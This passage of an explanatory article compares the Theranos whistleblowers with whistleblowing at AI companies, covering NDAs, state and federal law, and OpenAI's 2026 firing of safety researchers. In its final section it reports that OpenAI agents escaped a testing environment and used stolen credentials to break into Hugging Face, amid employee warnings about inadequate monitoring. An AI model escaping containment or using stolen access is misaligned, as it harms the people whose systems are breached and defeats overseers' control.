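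In May 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act closed part of the gap by giving people immunity under federal and state trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. An employer that leaves notice of this immunity out of a new confidentiality agreement cannot collect extra damages or legal fees from the employee under the Act. Cheung had written to CMS eight months earlier. The Act would have covered her letter if it had been in force then, as well as her conversation with her lawyer and probably Shultz's complaint under a false name.

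Immunity does not stop a company from suing. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an early case under the Act, an employee took company documents and gave them to his lawyer. A federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the company's lawsuit because the employee still had to establish the facts that entitled him to immunity. The Act's immunity provision also refers to trade secret law, so a company can try to sue for breach of the NDA instead. Courts often refuse to enforce an NDA against someone who reported a crime to the authorities, but a frightened employee may not know that.

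None of these four laws covers talking to a journalist, which is how the Theranos case became public. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports to supervisors, federal agencies and Congress, but not to the press. Boeing had dismissed two auditors who told a Seattle newspaper about weaknesses in its financial controls. Section 1102.5 does not list journalists either, Rule 21F-17 concerns only the SEC, and the remaining law covers confidential disclosures to an official or a lawyer.

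California has two other laws that might help a source. One lets a defendant who is sued over speech on a public issue ask the court early in the case to strike out the lawsuit, and the company must pay the defendant's legal costs if the request succeeds. The company can defeat the request by showing that it would probably win, and a signed NDA may be enough for that. The second law, the Silenced No More Act, took effect in 2022. It restricts agreements that stop employees from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, including any conduct they reasonably believe to be unlawful, and it does not limit whom they may tell. But the Act is part of the state's law on discrimination and harassment, and it is uncertain whether a court would count a faulty blood test as an act "in the workplace".

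Theranos threatened to sue Shultz but never did. A defendant can raise an immunity or ask a judge to strike out a claim only after a suit is filed. Shultz's family ran up its legal bills in negotiations, when neither option was available. Stronger legal protections would have improved his lawyers' position in those talks, but he would still have had to pay the lawyers.

### Turning the case into advice

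Cheung left the United States and worked in venture capital in Hong Kong, where she reviewed thousands of startups. In Ethical Systems' *A Theranos Whistleblower's Mission to Make Tech Ethical*, she said she had first thought of Theranos as "some very bizarre one-off scandal", but she found it common for young companies to lie to investors and mislead customers. She has called Theranos a "canary in the coal mine" for what happens when startups bring the habits of the software business into fields such as medicine, where mistakes injure people. She bases this on the many pitches she has read and gives no rate of misconduct.

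Cheung and Shultz founded a non-profit organisation, Ethics in Entrepreneurship. It aims to reach founders and employees while a company is small, and to build ethical checks into hiring, product development and fundraising. Cheung also suggested outside ethics committees, and argued that Theranos might have developed a product that worked if its board had been able to challenge the one it had.

Shultz has since started a biotechnology company that works on fertility, and he told NPR that he was under pressure to exaggerate both its technology and its expected revenue. Some investors tell him outright to multiply any realistic projection by two, four or ten. "I could see how this environment could create an Elizabeth Holmes," he said. If investors reward exaggeration, training founders in ethics may only put the honest ones at a disadvantage. A founder who has decided to deceive people can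 also deceive a committee. Outsiders without access to Theranos's raw laboratory data would have had little more evidence than George Shultz did.

The Tech Worker Handbook is instead written for employees. Ifeoma Ozoma, who also helped draft the Silenced No More Act, launched it in 2021 after publicly accusing her former employer, Pinterest, of discrimination despite having signed an NDA. It gives guidance on lawyers, journalists, and digital and physical security, and urges employees to prepare before they speak out. Shultz's experience supports that advice, since he had no lawyer of his own when he first faced Theranos's.

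The main problem with using Shultz as a model is that he had family money and a famous name. If his parents had not offered to sell their house, he might well have had to sign the documents Theranos gave him. The name helped him less than it seems, because his grandfather did not believe him and the company's lawyers reached him through the family. But reporters were more interested in a whistleblower whose grandfather had been secretary of state, and publicity gives some protection against a company that prefers to threaten people in private.

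Employees without family money cannot count on the SEC's reward programme as a substitute. The agency pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects, but only in cases where the penalties exceed $1 million. Holmes settled with the SEC for a penalty of $500,000, so her settlement alone would not have qualified a whistleblower for a reward.

Cheung's example is easier to follow than Shultz's because she had no relative on the board and no comparable fortune. Being junior had one advantage, since she had approved nothing. By contrast, Surekha Gangakhedkar, the manager who had resigned over the Walgreens launch, testified only after the court granted her immunity from prosecution, because her lawyer had said she would otherwise invoke her right not to incriminate herself. Cheung's letter to CMS cost far less than Shultz's long dispute with the company's lawyers. It was effective because a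 federal agency already had standards for blood tests, inspectors who could enter the laboratory and the power to close it.

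## The case in debates about AI companies, 2024–2026

Tyler Shultz now applies the Theranos case to AI himself. In 2026 he gave a talk to finance executives at a conference in Arlington, Texas, run by the software company HighRadius. He called Theranos a "physical black box" and AI a "metaphorical black box" that very few people understand, and he urged his audience to build companies "where people are willing to speak up".

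Theranos is only a loose comparison for AI companies. The company hid its Edison machine from outsiders, but anyone with access to it could test the same blood twice and see that the readings disagreed. Even developers only partly understand large AI models, because the models learn their behaviour from data rather than following written rules. An employee who suspects that a model is unsafe may therefore have no evidence as clear as a failed quality-control test.

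### Fake products and working ones

In an October 2026 podcast interview with the San Francisco Standard, Shultz said a company can easily fake capabilities it lacks and may never have (Constantin, 2026, *AI is easy to fake, Theranos whistleblower Tyler Shultz tells SF Standard*). He said investors struggle to tell a new technology from a "ChatGPT wrapper", a product that merely passes its customers' requests to OpenAI's chatbot. Theranos did something similar when it ran most of its tests on other companies' machines.

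Shultz blamed the investors too. He said people should no longer send a founder $100,000 after a half-hour chat over coffee. In his view, Holmes raised sums a thousand times larger in the same informal way, and the investors she deceived also enabled her by giving her power without checking her claims.

Prosecutors have brought cases of the kind he describes. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. They allege that Saniger raised more than $40 million by telling investors that Nate's AI completed online purchases by itself, when its automation rate was effectively zero and contractors in the Philippines were placing the orders by hand. As at Theranos, journalists reported the problem before prosecutors brought charges. The technology news site The Information had reported in 2022 that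 people were doing much of the work. Smaller cases have ended in settlements. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the SEC a combined $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI.

The comparison works for Nate but much less well for frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. Those models demonstrably work. They have produced mathematical proofs that software can verify line by line, and independent testers have measured their abilities on problems the developers had not seen. Theranos never had comparable evidence for the Edison. A frontier company may still exaggerate how reliable its models are or how much money they will make. But insiders who complain usually say that the product is dangerous or that the company tests it carelessly, and a more capable model can make both complaints more serious.

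### What an NDA can forbid

Shultz also told the Standard that the NDAs many employees of AI companies sign are overbearing and "likely illegal". The best-known agreements of this kind were OpenAI's. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticising the company, even with facts that were not secret, and from disclosing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

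Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had worked on forecasting and governance, refused to sign OpenAI's paperwork. He had about $1.7 million of equity at risk, most of his wealth. Theranos had threatened Shultz with a lawsuit that might have cost him money, but OpenAI was threatening to take money Kokotajlo already had and would not have needed to go to court to do it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained similar terms and his signature. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and said it never had. It dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and released former employees from existing ones, unless the company had also agreed not to disparage them.

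In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC about other terms in OpenAI's agreements, which they said had required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and to give up their right to whistleblower rewards. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures. If the complaint is accurate, the agreements broke Rule 21F-17, which the SEC had enforced against KBR for requiring similar permission.

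Shultz is therefore right about some clauses. An NDA cannot lawfully stop an employee from reporting a suspected securities violation to the SEC or, in California, a suspected breach of the law to any government agency. Trade-secret immunity protects these reports if they are confidential. Federal labour law also lets most employees who are not supervisors discuss their pay and working conditions, including with journalists, but it would often not protect a warning that a model endangers the public.

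But his claim is too broad if it refers to NDAs as a whole. An illegal clause does not usually cancel the rest of a contract, and many companies now add a sentence exempting reports to the authorities. With that exemption, an NDA can ordinarily forbid an engineer to share the company's training methods, security arrangements or plans for unreleased models with a journalist, a competitor or an outside research group. Employees who read "likely illegal" as permission to talk to a reporter could be fired and lose any lawsuit that follows.

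### Dangers that break no law

The best-known argument for going further is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published in June 2024 by 13 current and former employees of AI companies. The signatories were seven former OpenAI employees, four current ones, and two people from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* incorrectly described all 13 as former OpenAI employees.

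They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because these "focus on illegal activity", whereas many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. They asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements covering criticism about risk, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, and to tolerate open criticism as long as employees protected trade secrets. Their most contentious request was that companies not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

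Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who had represented the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, helped the group. He told Gazetteer SF that he wanted them to be free "to identify risks that are not being appropriately dealt with".

Critics complained that the signers offered few specifics, and the letter described no particular incident. The agreements it criticised may partly explain why. Kokotajlo did describe one incident to The New York Times. He said Microsoft had tested a version of Bing containing OpenAI's GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. The incident shows why the signers wanted new protections, since skipping the board broke a promise between the two companies but has not been shown to have broken any law.

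Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, objected instead that the letter would in effect let safety staff disclose confidential information whenever they judged it right, and that such disclosures could be dangerous. Companies would find it hard to plan around such a right, because its limits would depend on each employee's estimate of a risk that experts dispute.

The Theranos whistleblowers reported problems that already existed. Another laboratory could have checked Shultz's claim about the syphilis test, CLIA already set the standard, and CMS could enforce it. An employee who thinks that a future model might escape human control is making a forecast and has no test figures for others to check. In 2024, American law set no standard for such a model and gave no agency the job of inspecting it.

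### New laws in California, Washington and Brussels

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has partly filled this gap since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. A company can therefore break the law by breaking a safety promise in its framework. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the Act creates no agency to inspect AI companies as CMS inspects laboratories.

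SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against certain employees for reporting concerns, and from using a contract or policy to stop them from reporting. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

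These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. An employee who checked new models before release, as Shultz checked new blood tests, would probably qualify, but one who noticed a fault while operating the systems, as Cheung did, might not. An employee who did not qualify would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law and show a suspected breach of some other rule.

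Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would protect employees and contractors across the AI industry who report a serious security vulnerability, a breach of federal law, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It would therefore address the signers' complaint about risks that break no law. Employees could report internally, to regulators or to Congress, and no employment contract could waive their rights. As of December 2026, the bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January.

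The European Union offers the widest protection of the three. Since 2 August 2026 its Whistleblower Directive has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act, and it covers contractors and former staff as well as employees. Unlike the American measures, it can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example if the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the EU's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines. These rules and their regulator are the closest existing equivalent to CLIA and CMS. But the whistleblower still has to report a breach of EU law, and it is doubtful how much the Directive would help an employee in San Francisco.

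### OpenAI's dismissals in 2026

Three dismissals at OpenAI soon tested the American rules. In July 2026 the company revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a testing environment. They had used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI gave two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, six days to examine the incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

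At the end of September, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the incident. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that the company said they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

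The three replied on 8 October with an open letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other advisory bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and urged the company to keep working with outside researchers. The next day OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

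Their individual accounts differ, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak said OpenAI told him, by phone or in person, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. "I never shared company IP," he wrote, and according to the joint letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang said the company fired her for opening an executive's email. She explained that she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove that access.

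OpenAI told NPR that all three researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also released an internal memo in which a research leader agreed with the researchers' recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers". On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions and requested answers by 13 November. They asked what the fired researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information. Constantin (2026), in *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*, writes that OpenAI had reportedly checked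 the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood.

The law probably doesn't protect the three people OpenAI fired. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, wrote that California protects whistleblowers who report to the government or inside their company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. Bullock thought disclosures to outside safety groups "probably shouldn't be" protected, but withheld judgement on whether OpenAI was right to fire the three. SB 53 might well have covered them if they had taken evidence of a catastrophic risk to California's attorney general, but METR is not on the Act's list of recipients.

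Like Theranos, the company based its case on the handling of information and took an interest in employees' private contacts, though checking phones during an internal investigation is far less intrusive than paying detectives to follow people. Wang said that colleagues were hearing "vague rumors" meant to discredit the three. Secretive habits, such as using disappearing messages, show that a person fears discovery but reveal little about whether the person has done wrong. Shultz used a false name and a prepaid phone, and his allegations were sound.

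The differences are larger. Shultz and Cheung reported specific failures that their company denied. OpenAI had itself disclosed the attack on Hugging Face and invited METR in, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. By his account, he was less a whistleblower than an employee whom the company punished for an authorised task. No public evidence shows that the three were reporting a danger that OpenAI was hiding. Neither side has published the messages, so outsiders cannot tell whether the three broke the rules. In the Theranos case, inspectors and courts eventually obtained the records.

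OpenAI's interest in confidentiality is also stronger than Theranos's was. Theranos used trade secrecy largely to conceal that its analyser did not work. A description of a frontier company's infrastructure could help a competitor or a foreign intelligence service steal a model, or help criminals attack the company's systems, even if the person who shares it means well. Any employer may also object to staff reading an executive's email. These are reasons to control what leaves the company and how, but they do not explain why OpenAI would decline to tell Korbak, who presumably knew what he had written, which of his messages broke the rules.

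The House Democrats' letter also contains a closer parallel with Shultz and Cheung. Citing The New York Times, the Democrats wrote that two other OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. Holmes had told Surekha Gangakhedkar much the same before the Walgreens launch.

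That warning was also specific enough to check. In late October OpenAI said that when it replayed the attack through its new monitoring system, the system flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The figure may overstate the system's performance, because engineers who already know how an attack unfolded have an easier task than those watching for an unknown one. Even so, it suggests that the two employees had identified a real and fixable weakness. They had raised it with their managers, which California law protects, but the company kept to its schedule.
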